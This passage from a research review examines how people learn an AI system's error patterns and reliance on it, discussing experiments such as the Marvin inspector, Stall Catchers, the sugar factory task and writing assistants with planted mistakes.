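Workers could cope with a rule that sometimes failed to produce an error. They did little better than chance once errors also turned up where the rule did not predict them. It is tempting to conclude that people cannot learn a boundary with errors on both sides, but the payoffs offer another explanation. Outside the rule, accepting advice that is right 85 percent of the time earns

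0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

Over 20 such objects, a worker would typically gain 68 cents and lose 48 cents, in three separate losses. Someone who had worked out the rule might still prefer to press the button every time to avoid those losses, giving up only a cent per object on average.

Workers would also need a long time to learn that accepting was worthwhile, because they have to tell a success rate of 85 percent from the break-even rate of 80 percent. After *n* objects, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.85 × 0.15/*n*), so two standard errors shrink to five percentage points only when *n* reaches about 200. The companion experiment lasted only 150 rounds. Weak incentives may therefore account for part of the failure, and a study that paid workers only to predict Marvin's errors would show how much.

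The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying. People who tried hard but never found the rule would also score badly, so the remaining workers probably learned better than most people would. The effect on comparisons between conditions is less clear. If the researchers cut a quarter of each condition, about 19 workers remained in each. If they cut a quarter of the whole study, the hard conditions lost the most people, and the true differences between conditions are larger than the published ones.

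The random labels make the experiment cleaner, but they keep people from using their own judgment of the right answer as a clue, which they often can do elsewhere. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI about an X-ray has reason to doubt it in that case, even without knowing when it usually makes mistakes.

### A rule that contradicts expectations

In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each watched 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, they saw which colour an AI had chosen as the most numerous and how confident it was, and had to judge whether it was right. They earned one cent for each correct judgement. The colours were equally numerous and the AI was right half the time, so its confidence was the only useful clue.

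The researchers changed the relation between confidence and accuracy:

| AI's confidence | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for an overconfident or underconfident AI within 50 trials, or about nine minutes. They had much more difficulty with the reversed AI, although its errors were as regular as those of the standard one. Both patterns depended on a single clue with a cut-off at 50 percent, and someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97 percent of the answers correctly. The two boundaries are equally easy by Bansal and colleagues' three measures, so the difference must come from people's expectation that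 a confident AI would be right.

Li and Steyvers describe these expectations with an equation for how a person converts the AI's stated confidence *c* into a perceived chance *v* that it is right:

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*))

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is how much weight the person gives to its stated confidence. Both change after each trial in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. At the start, *b* averaged about 0.6 and *w* about 0.7, so people took a stated confidence of 60 percent to mean about a 70 percent chance that the AI was right. By the end, people with the overconfident AI had a *b* of −1.9 and a *w* of roughly 2.8, so they took the same stated confidence to mean about a 32 percent chance.

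To learn the reversed pattern, a person has to make *w* negative. Forty-four percent of the participants with the reversed AI never learned it, by the researchers' criterion of more than 60 percent correct in the last 20 trials. In the other conditions, fewer than 15 percent failed. Those who failed to learn the reversed pattern gave up their original belief, but their *w* ended near zero, so they treated the AI's confidence as meaningless even though it was highly informative.

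This experiment shows that people can quickly learn an imperfect pattern when they lose something by ignoring it. It does not answer the question about Marvin, because the patterns here had much less noise than the boundary with errors on both sides, where even a worker who knew the rule would misjudge Marvin 15 percent of the time.

Expectations appeared to matter less in Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. The researchers were interested in AI's tendency to fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew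 the right diagram.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more, because such failures are more surprising.

However, an average bid is weak evidence of whether people had learned the pattern. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid low for those and high for complex ones, and the two bids could cancel out in the average. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up that varies how easily people can notice the pattern, for example by tying errors to unusual characters in the labels or making errors random. They expect that a hard-to-see pattern would deter people more than one that is merely odd.

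### Beliefs that users bring with them

People have beliefs about an AI before they see it make a mistake. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, measured these with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. In its simplest form,

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

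The chance of a correct answer is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and 73 percent when ability is one unit higher. Kelly and colleagues applied this idea to the scores that people predict for an AI on different topics. From a person's predictions, they estimated how able the person believes the AI to be and how difficult the person thinks the questions are for it. These estimates reflect the person's mental model more directly than a game score does, because a game score also depends on payoffs and willingness to take risks.

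The study's 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an AI. A third of the participants never found out how the partner had done. They expected another person to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 on average, and an AI to beat them by 3.0. They also expected the AI's scores to vary less across topics.

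Participants who saw the actual scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. The researchers had matched the AI's performance to the human partners' on each topic, but even after all 16 sets, people with a high-scoring partner still rated an AI about 0.6 points above a person. The study dates from January 2023 and its language models were weak by current standards, so expecting very high scores would be more reasonable today. Expecting an AI to be about equally good at everything is a bigger obstacle to learning its error boundary, because people who expect this have no reason to look for one.

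People also carry beliefs about an AI from one task to the next. In Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people used what appeared to be a single AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers set its accuracy separately for each task. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Carrying over some of a belief is reasonable, since a system that does one thing well may do others well, but in this experiment it misled people at the start of the next task.

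Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a user believes an AI is 80 percent accurate and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier answers. The next ten answers include only four correct ones. Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

(8 + 4)/(10 + 10) = 60 percent

A user who moves half as far ends up at 70 percent. Bids in Anthis and colleagues' experiment also seem to have changed too little. With a 50-cent reward, a person who is indifferent to risk should bid half a cent for each percentage point of expected success. Going from one failure in ten to five in ten lowers the observed success rate by 40 points, which would justify a 20-cent drop, but bids fell by six cents. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, because participants knew that their own instructions to the tool would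 also affect the result.

### Players who could not name the errors

The workers in the Marvin study only had to study Marvin. Most people who take advice from an AI also have to judge the case themselves, as the players did in Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*. They played Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in the brains of mice and deciding whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or stalled. Fifty-eight existing players judged 40 videos with an AI assistant and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 40 with the assistant but without the answers.

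The assistant was always right 75 percent of the time, so it made ten errors in each set of 40. What differed was where the errors fell. At the end, the researchers asked whether the assistant had made more errors on flowing vessels, more on stalled vessels, or equal numbers:

| Assistant | Errors on 20 flowing vessels | Errors on 20 stalled vessels | Players who described the errors correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
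| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 12 of 19 |
| Missed stalls | 1 | 9 | 4 of 17 |
| Reported too many stalls | 9 | 1 | 5 of 16 |

Most players thought the errors were equally common in both directions, whichever assistant they had, but this was true only of the balanced one. Of the 33 players with a lopsided assistant, nine identified the direction of the errors, about as many as would be expected from guessing. In a separate question, 72 percent of players said they did not know or were unsure what types of error the assistant made.

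The error boundary for the assistant that reported too many stalls was very short: a player needed only to be wary whenever it answered "stalled". But only nine of its 28 "stalled" answers in each set were wrong (32 percent), so the rule was noisier than any of Marvin's. Players also saw the correct answers for only 40 of the assistant's recommendations. When players stopped seeing the correct answers, their average rating of the assistant rose from 2.45 to 3.32 out of 5, although its accuracy was the same. Without feedback, they probably overlooked many of its errors.

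Players still rejected some kinds of bad advice more often than others. They followed wrong advice in 13 percent of videos when their assistant tended to miss stalls, but in only 8 percent when it tended to report too many. Working alone, they had recognised 75 percent of flowing vessels and 57 percent of stalled ones. They could therefore often see that a vessel labelled stalled was flowing, even if they didn't know that the assistant tended to make this mistake.

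People's behaviour can also follow a system's pattern of errors when their general opinion of the system does not. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with the help of a collision warning. One version of the warning tended to miss collisions, and another tended to give false alarms. The faulty versions were right 70 percent of the time and were compared with a perfect version, according to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a presentation by one of the researchers (Yamani, 2025).

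Researchers who study warnings distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance in a narrow sense, which is taking no action when it is silent. For example, people comply with a smoke detector when they leave the building because it went off, and rely on it when they sleep soundly because it is quiet. In the drone task, people sensibly complied less with the system that gave false alarms and relied less on the one that missed collisions. Yet both kinds of error lowered their trust ratings by similar amounts, so the ratings alone would not have shown this difference in behavior.

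Jackson and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, but outside the laboratory one kind is often easier to notice than the other. Yamani also describes error rates of about 30 percent as unrealistically high. People would have much less to learn from if errors were both rarer and harder to notice. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that direct comparisons of error patterns are still scarce.

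### Updates that move the error boundary

A developer may change an AI's error boundary after a user has learned it correctly. Bansal and colleagues' companion paper gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98 percent accurate instead of 95 but makes its errors on elderly patients, so her mental model is now wrong about the patients for whom she trusts the AI most.

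To test this, Bansal and colleagues had workers play 150 rounds with Marvin and raised its accuracy from 80 to 85 percent at round 75. For some workers, the updated Marvin made mistakes only on kinds of objects it had already got wrong. If it had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it was now wrong only about small blue squares. These workers' scores improved. For others, Marvin started to make mistakes on objects it had previously got right, and they ended up with lower scores than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80 percent.

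The payoffs help explain why the extra accuracy was worth so little. Over the remaining 75 rounds, an improvement of five percentage points gave about four more correct recommendations, worth a total of 15 cents to a worker who knew exactly when to accept. Accepting one wrong recommendation cost 16 cents, so a worker who made one additional mistake while learning the new boundary lost the update's entire benefit. With a smaller penalty or more rounds, the gain from the same update could have outweighed such mistakes.

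Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training methods produce such disruptive updates. They defined a compatibility score as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version got 80 of 100 cases right. If the new version gets 85 right but gets 8 of the original 80 wrong, its score is 72/80 = 0.9. They trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every classifier improved, but the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version gets 60 percent of the cases that the old one got right wrong. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a bigger change than most updates, so these figures probably exaggerate the usual disruption.

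The proposed remedy was to train the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version had got right. A developer can adjust the size of this penalty. The first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly and later gains reduced it more, so a developer could avoid some of the disruption with almost no loss of accuracy.

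## Whether a harder task does damage of its own

Workers who took advice from Marvin, the simulated inspector, had little to do except study its mistakes, and they saw the right answer after every part. Few people who use automation at work have either advantage. Pilots have an aircraft to fly, and a doctor may wait months to find out whether an AI's diagnosis was correct. A demanding job might therefore leave people with a poor mental model of even a simple system.

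### How a hard task could hide a system's errors

One possible cause is lack of attention. To learn when a system fails, people have to notice what it did and in what circumstances, and a demanding job leaves less time for this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, describes attention as central to both poor monitoring and bad decisions made with automated advice. Most of the pilots in Pizziol and colleagues' experiment missed an unwanted climb while busy following instructions from air traffic control.

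Another possible cause is lack of feedback. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and its users find out only by spotting the errors themselves. A user who recognises 90 percent of the errors has 18 examples to learn from. One who recognises 30 percent has six, and if she assumes the other answers were correct, she will think the system is right 94 percent of the time instead of 80. If the six errors fall evenly into three kinds, she has only two examples of each.

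People who find a task hard also suspect errors where there are none. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. They were right nearly 90 percent of the time when they saw the faces for two seconds, but only about 60 percent when they saw them for 0.2 seconds. Suppose such people compare their answers with those of a system that is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the system's:

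| Person's accuracy alone | Disagreements when the system is wrong | Disagreements when the system is right | Disagreements that reveal a system error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 60% | 12 | 32 | 27% |

At 60 percent accuracy, a disagreement tells the person very little, since the system is wrong in 20 percent of all cases anyway.

There is some indirect evidence that people overlook errors on hard tasks. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that people lose more trust in automation when it fails at easy tasks, because they notice those failures more. The Stall Catchers players also rated their assistant higher once they stopped seeing the correct answers. Neither result shows that harder tasks produce less accurate mental models. Harder tasks could even make some people's models more accurate, because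 someone who can't do a job alone has more reason to study the system that helps with it.

### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. People missed more failures when the monitoring was more mentally demanding. They also monitored less well when the system was more reliable and as they gained experience with it. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to describe the same studies, reports that performance on the demanding monitoring tasks kept declining with experience.

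Bailey and Scerbo measured how well people detected failures and how much they trusted the automation, but neither measures people's mental models. An operator may know that a gauge fails about once an hour and still miss a failure because they are looking elsewhere. Trust rose with the system's reliability, as it should if people are judging the system sensibly, but people who trusted it more also monitored it less well.

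Missed failures could still lead to a worse mental model later. The researchers also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Anyone who missed it would have seen no evidence that the automation could fail, and would have had no reason to watch it more closely next time. A prediction test after the last session could have shown whether these people came to believe that the automation could not fail.

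The results are also hard to attribute to the task alone. The displays people monitor are part of both the system and the task, so a more demanding display may make both more complex.

### Relying more without believing anything different

Experiments on AI advice more often measure reliance than mental models. In *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024), 258 people planned trips with an AI's help. The tasks differed between groups in how much information they involved and how predictable the outcome was. People with complex and uncertain tasks relied more on the AI and were worse at accepting its advice only when they should. Their trust in it was no different.

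People can have good reason to rely more on a system when their own judgment gets worse, so heavier reliance on the AI in harder tasks doesn't necessarily mean that they have a worse model of it. Suppose a system is right 80 percent of the time on both easy and hard cases, and a person working alone is right 90 percent of the time on easy cases and 60 percent on hard ones. If she can't tell which recommendations are wrong, she should ignore the system on easy cases and follow it on every hard one. She then accepts every wrong recommendation on the hard cases, although her belief about the system is correct throughout.

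*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates the difficulty of telling cases apart from the difficulty of forming accurate beliefs. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation.

A common measure of over-reliance can rise even when people ignore the AI completely. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that ten used what they call the traditional view, which counts over-reliance whenever the AI and the person's final answer are both wrong. If a task has only two possible answers, a person who is right 90 percent of the time alone will, on average, agree with two of 20 wrong recommendations. If a harder task lowers her accuracy to 60 percent, she will agree with eight. Her measured over-reliance rises from 10 to 40 percent, although the AI influenced none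 of her answers.

Another ten studies avoided this problem by asking people for an answer before showing the advice. Researchers can then count how often people keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong, and how often they abandon a wrong answer when the AI is right. These counts leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. They better measure how advice changes decisions, but they still don't measure what people believe about the AI. Someone may keep a correct answer because she knows the AI's weakness or because she is stubborn.

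Reliance can also change without any new evidence about the system. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people searched for objects in pictures. Participants were more likely to use an automated aid when the researchers labelled the task difficult, whether or not it was.

Time pressure had a similar effect on reliance in one experiment on reading pathology images. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The weight measures how far they moved from their own estimate towards the AI's. The hurried participants may have forgotten what they knew about the AI, or they may have realised that their own estimates were less dependable, and the weights can't distinguish between these explanations.

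Harder tasks don't always make people more likely to follow the AI. In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) had people work in pairs and found that high complexity and uncertainty made the groups less accurate and more likely to disagree with the AI. If reliance were a measure of how accurate people's mental models are, the same kind of difficulty would seem to affect those models differently depending on whether people worked alone. A simpler explanation is that a partner gives people someone else to rely on.

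### Experiments that kept the system the same

Cases that are harder for people are often harder for the AI too, so the system's error rate can change with the task. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by setting each aid's accuracy in advance. They asked 36 university students to sort shapes into circles and ellipses. The difficult cases were shapes close to the boundary between the two. One aid was right 82 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, which is chance level. Each student completed 400 trials with each aid and 400 without one.

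Zhang and colleagues found that the aids helped people with the difficult shapes, although even correct advice did not generally make people process the shapes more efficiently. In a second experiment, they mixed aids of different reliability at random instead of presenting them in separate blocks, and reliability then had less effect on performance. People may have had trouble keeping track of which aid was which. But the researchers measured speed and accuracy, which can't show whether the students had wrong beliefs about the aids or just too little time to use correct ones.

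Students in the first experiment also learned the right answer after every trial, so they soon found out when an aid was wrong, even on difficult shapes. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether hard tasks remove feedback, though it could still show an effect of attention. The researchers excluded four students who were right less than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice on difficult shapes. They took this as a sign that the students were not making an effort, but someone who trusted the aid too much when the task was hard would also do this badly.

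Anthis and colleagues showed people an AI tool drawing diagrams and collected something closer to a measure of fidelity. Before seeing each of the ten results, participants predicted whether the tool would succeed, earning 10 cents for each correct prediction. The published results cover the participants' later bids and attitudes but not these predictions.

Accurate predictions would not necessarily show that participants had noticed that difficulty mattered. They saw the diagrams roughly from easiest to hardest or the reverse, so a tool that failed on the five easiest would fail five times in a row and succeed five times in a row. Someone who always expected the last result to repeat would be right on eight of the last nine diagrams. The experiment also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong, while everyone later faced the same mixture of easy and hard diagrams. It therefore tested how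 people react to a pattern of errors more than whether a harder task prevents them from learning one.

The study provided evidence that beliefs and reliance can change separately. Errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' expectations of AI, such as whether it makes them more productive, significantly more than errors on hard diagrams did, but average bids hardly differed. The exception was a small group of people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five errors, they bid significantly less if the errors had been on easy diagrams.

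In Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, 134 people with managerial jobs in industry used either a chatbot or a dashboard to answer questions about a simulated factory. Both gave access to the same data. Each person completed three tasks that required progressively more pieces of information and more steps to combine them. These are the average scores, as a percentage of the points available:

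| Task | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 93 | 86 |
| Medium complexity | 87 | 83 |
| High complexity | 47 | 50 |

The chatbot users began with an advantage and lost it as the tasks got harder. They also found the work less demanding than the dashboard users did, but this difference shrank too. Figliè and colleagues suggest that people doing a complex task need to compare several facts and check where an answer came from, and that both are easier when the data stay on the screen.

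Figliè and colleagues measured accuracy, time, workload and intended reliance, but not mental models. Participants rated, for example, how likely they would be to act solely on information from the chatbot or dashboard, and the two groups' ratings did not reliably differ. A manager who scored badly on the hardest task might have misunderstood what the chatbot could do, or understood it but combined the facts wrongly. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order. Practice should have helped with the later tasks, so it is unlikely to explain the fall in scores, but it could have changed the difference between the two groups.

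### A simulated population

Computer simulations can make the feedback argument more precise. Ahana Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 users who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. Over-reliance rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest with a poor AI, and to 0.16 with a good one.

These figures come from simulated users, so they are not evidence about real people. Biswas's equations build in the assumptions that on harder tasks the AI is right less often, users are worse at detecting wrong answers, and checking takes more effort. The simulated users also get their best information about the AI only when they check it. The simulation shows that these assumptions together are enough to produce over-reliance, but experiments are needed to establish whether real users fit them.

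One of Biswas's calculations holds whatever people are like. Suppose an AI is fully right 80 percent of the time, partly right 10 percent and wrong 10 percent, and accepting its answers unchecked is the best choice available. If a partly right answer counts as half an error, even a user with perfectly accurate beliefs has an average over-reliance score of

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15

A score above zero therefore does not imply that the user's mental model is wrong.

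### Separating the task from the system

Researchers have rarely tried to separate the two kinds of complexity. In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023) reviewed 127 articles on decisions made with AI and identified only three that considered task complexity in their design. One was Bansal and colleagues' study of Marvin, which varied the number of visible features. In another, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people had more trouble detecting an AI's errors when there were more features. In the third, Tolmeijer and colleagues found no effect of complexity on performance, which Salimzadeh and colleagues attribute to learning during the experiment.

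Three years later, Raees and Papangelis found that researchers still often leave task difficulty out when they measure appropriate reliance. They warn that the same measure may not work equally well for tasks of different complexity. Only four of the 22 studies they examined recorded how well people understood the AI's advice, and all four relied on people's own ratings.

The usual experiments on explanations can also mix the effects of task complexity with those of system complexity. When Salimzadeh and colleagues counted the information in each task, they included the explanations, because people have to read and interpret them. In one experiment on predicting reoffending, this raised the count from 12 items to 14 for some kinds of explanation. An explanation that makes a system less opaque can therefore make the user's task more complex, and the two effects may cancel out.

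The evidence so far gives good reason to think that hard tasks impair monitoring, and some reason to think that they increase reliance. It does not establish that they make mental models less accurate when the system stays the same. An experiment could test this by adapting the simulated production line, with three things varied independently:

| What varies | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
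| Worker's task | Spot a visible crack | Combine three measurements to identify a defect |
| Inspector's error rule | One clause | Two clauses |
| Feedback | Correct answer after every part | No correct answers |

This makes eight groups. The inspector would be wrong on 20 percent of parts in every group, and its errors would depend on colour and size, which all workers could see equally well. Afterwards, workers would predict whether the inspector would be right about new parts, with no time limit and no defects to find. The inspector would be wrong about half of these parts, so a worker who always predicted success would score only 50 percent. The researchers would record reliance separately, during the work.

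Lack of attention would be the likely cause if the harder task lowered prediction scores even when workers saw every correct answer. If it lowered them only when workers saw no correct answers, they more likely could not recognise the inspector's errors. The experiment would also show whether a two-clause rule does more harm when the task is hard.

That last comparison needs a large sample. The researchers would need about 350 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the easy and hard tasks. They would need about 1,400 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the rule's effects on the two tasks.

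## Whether a more accurate mental model improves decisions

An experiment of that kind would show what makes people's mental models inaccurate, but not whether the inaccuracy leads to worse decisions. All three views rest on the assumption that it does. Some evidence supports this assumption. People who had studied Kieras and Bovair's diagram found more shortcuts, and the StarCraft II players in Druce and colleagues' study scored higher once they understood the AI's failures. But in one of the best-known experiments on the subject, people became more skilled without understanding the system any better.

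### The sugar factory

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, psychologists at the University of Oxford, had people manage a simulated sugar factory. The manager decides how many workers to hire on each turn and tries to keep output at a set level. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation that determines the output:

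new output = 2 × workers − previous output

The workforce can range from 100 to 1,200 workers, and output from 1,000 to 12,000 tons. On about two-thirds of turns, the program also raises or lowers output by 1,000 tons.

Managers do not see the equation, and the minus sign makes it hard to guess. Suppose the target is 9,000 tons, the factory has just produced 6,000, and the manager hires 800 workers twice in a row. Without the random part, the output is first

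2 × 8 − 6 = 10

and then

2 × 8 − 10 = 6

The same workforce produces 10,000 tons on one turn and 6,000 on the next, which would confuse someone who believes that more workers simply make more sugar. A manager who knew the equation would add the target to the previous output and halve the result. After an output of 7,000 tons, this gives (9 + 7)/2 = 8, or 800 workers. When the answer falls halfway between two permitted workforces, either one brings the output within 1,000 tons of the target, which the researchers counted as a success. If the random changes are equally likely to go up or down, this manager would succeed on about 25 turns in 30.

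After the task, people answered written questions about the system. For example, they might have to predict the output with 900 workers when the current output was 6,000 tons (the answer is 12,000 tons). Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering the questions. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved control only when people also had to talk through what they were doing. Talking without instruction improved neither control nor answers.

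People who controlled the factory better tended to answer questions about it less accurately. Across ten experimental conditions, the correlation between control scores and question scores averaged −0.31, although only one of the ten correlations was clearly different from zero by itself.

### Unconscious learning or a poor test

Broadbent and his colleagues proposed that people learn such tasks in two ways. One is deliberate and produces knowledge they can report. In the other, people gradually pick up which events go together, and the resulting knowledge is hard to put into words. Berry later suggested a simpler explanation with Axel Buchner and Joachim Funke.

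The factory has 12 × 12 = 144 combinations of previous output and workforce. A manager who keeps output close to 9,000 tons sees the same few combinations repeatedly, while a struggling manager sees many more. The questions covered the whole range, so good managers had to answer some about situations they had never been in.

Buchner and colleagues tested this with 38 students, who each managed the factory for two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who saw more combinations hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) but answered more of the questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 56 percent of the questions about combinations they had seen and 39 percent of the others.

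The correlation between students' control scores and their answer scores was −0.10, which could easily be chance. It strengthened to −0.73 when the researchers excluded ten students, most of whom had done well at both or badly at both. But the researchers used those same two scores to choose whom to exclude, and excluding such students tends to produce a negative correlation among the rest.

A second experiment, with 81 students, partly contradicted the explanation. Students who had a new target in each block saw about 40 combinations, compared with 31 for those whose target stayed the same. Seeing more combinations should have helped them answer the questions, but they answered 8.2 of the 24 correctly, compared with 9.7 for the other group. Buchner and colleagues suggest that they saw too many combinations to remember.

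Shanks and St. John (1994) objected to the idea of unconscious learning more generally. In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, they examined the evidence for separate conscious and unconscious learning systems. They argued that a test can show knowledge to be unconscious only if it measures exactly the knowledge people were using and is sensitive enough to detect everything they consciously know. They found no satisfactory demonstration of unconscious learning by this standard.

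Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning*, preferred to ask whether people know that they know. By their criterion, knowledge is unconscious if people perform above chance while believing they are guessing, or if their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. They considered this the most promising approach but thought convincing evidence was still lacking. The system also seems to matter, since Berry and Broadbent (1988) found that the gap between skill and reportable knowledge depended on how obvious the link was between a decision and its effect.

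The questions covered far more than a manager needs to know, whether or not the learning was unconscious. Once output is near the target, a manager needs only five of the 144 combinations: 900 workers after an output of 8,000, 9,000 or 10,000 tons, 800 after 7,000, and 1,000 after 11,000. Someone who had memorised only these would succeed on about five turns in six, as often as someone who knew the equation, but could fail a test on the rest of the system.

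A manager can have moderate success without responding to the output. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 managers who always hired 900 workers. These managers hit the target on an average of 10.3 turns out of 30, while the real students averaged 7.6 in their first block and about 9 in their second. A student who hit the target ten times may therefore have understood nothing about the factory. Buchner and colleagues also cite a 1989 experiment by Stanley and colleagues in which people controlled an equivalent system better after receiving a simple rule for choosing what to do next. Such a rule can help even when it has little to do with how the system works.

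### Teaching people how a recommender works

An early study of an intelligent system gave more encouraging results. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) had 62 people use an internet radio service for five days. Users could rate songs, say what was wrong with them, and tell a station to prefer or avoid music matching certain descriptions.

All participants had a 15-minute lesson on how to use the service. About half had another 15 minutes on how it chose songs, including how it measured the similarity between two artists. The service compared the words people used to describe each artist and gave more weight to distinctive words. A user who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer a station more effectively than "oldies".

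The researchers then asked six questions about which of four actions would best achieve a particular result, such as playing more artists similar to the Beatles. They added the person's confidence rating, from 1 to 4, to the score for each correct answer and subtracted it for each wrong one, so scores could range from −24 to 24. People who had received the extra lesson scored higher, both immediately and five days later.

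The group that did not receive the lesson did not score significantly better over the five days of using the radio, but their average confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. By then they were about as confident as the people who had received the lesson, who understood the system better.

It is less clear whether understanding led to better playlists. The extra lesson did not make people significantly more satisfied with the music, and their final scores did not predict their satisfaction. People whose scores improved more over the five days were more likely to say adjusting the radio had been worth the effort, but this improvement explained only 7 percent of the variation in their answers.

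Among people who had received the extra lesson, those whose understanding improved most also made more adjustments. Kulesza and colleagues take this as a sign that better understanding helped people adjust the radio. People may also have learned by making adjustments, although the researchers point out that the other group showed no such relationship. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure too, because the service had songs by only about 5,300 artists, and some people wanted music it lacked.

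The extra lesson taught a structural model (how the system works), but the questions tested a functional one (how to use it). As with Kieras and Bovair's diagram, people could use what they learned about the mechanism to work out what to do.

### A writing assistant with planted mistakes

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) expected a structural model to help people catch an AI's mistakes. They asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a cover letter in up to 20 minutes. Whenever a writer pressed a key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers had programmed it to put a spelling or grammatical mistake into two of every five suggestions.

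Half the writers first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model produced the suggestions and how the assistant filtered them. Writers who watched the longer video averaged 6.1 out of 7 on a test of understanding, compared with 5.2 for those who watched the shorter one. The largest difference was on a question about filtering, which 79 percent of the longer-video group and 21 percent of the shorter-video group answered correctly.

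The group with the better understanding wrote letters with more mistakes, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly. The difference was moderate, about 0.67 standard deviations. Of the suggestions this group accepted, 23 percent contained a planted mistake, compared with 15 percent in the other group, although that difference could be chance. If writers had ignored the mistakes when choosing, about 40 percent of the suggestions they accepted would have contained one, so both groups must have avoided many of them. The two groups' letters were rated about equally for relevance, flow and tone.

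The longer video may not have caused the extra mistakes. In a pilot with eight people, the group that watched it accepted fewer flawed suggestions than the other group (11 percent compared with 22 percent). In the main experiment, 42 percent of the longer-video group were native English speakers, compared with 67 percent of the other group. After the researchers adjusted for this difference, the groups did not differ significantly on either measure of accepted mistakes. The researchers did not publish the same check for mistakes in the finished letters. The experiment is weak evidence that structural knowledge does harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

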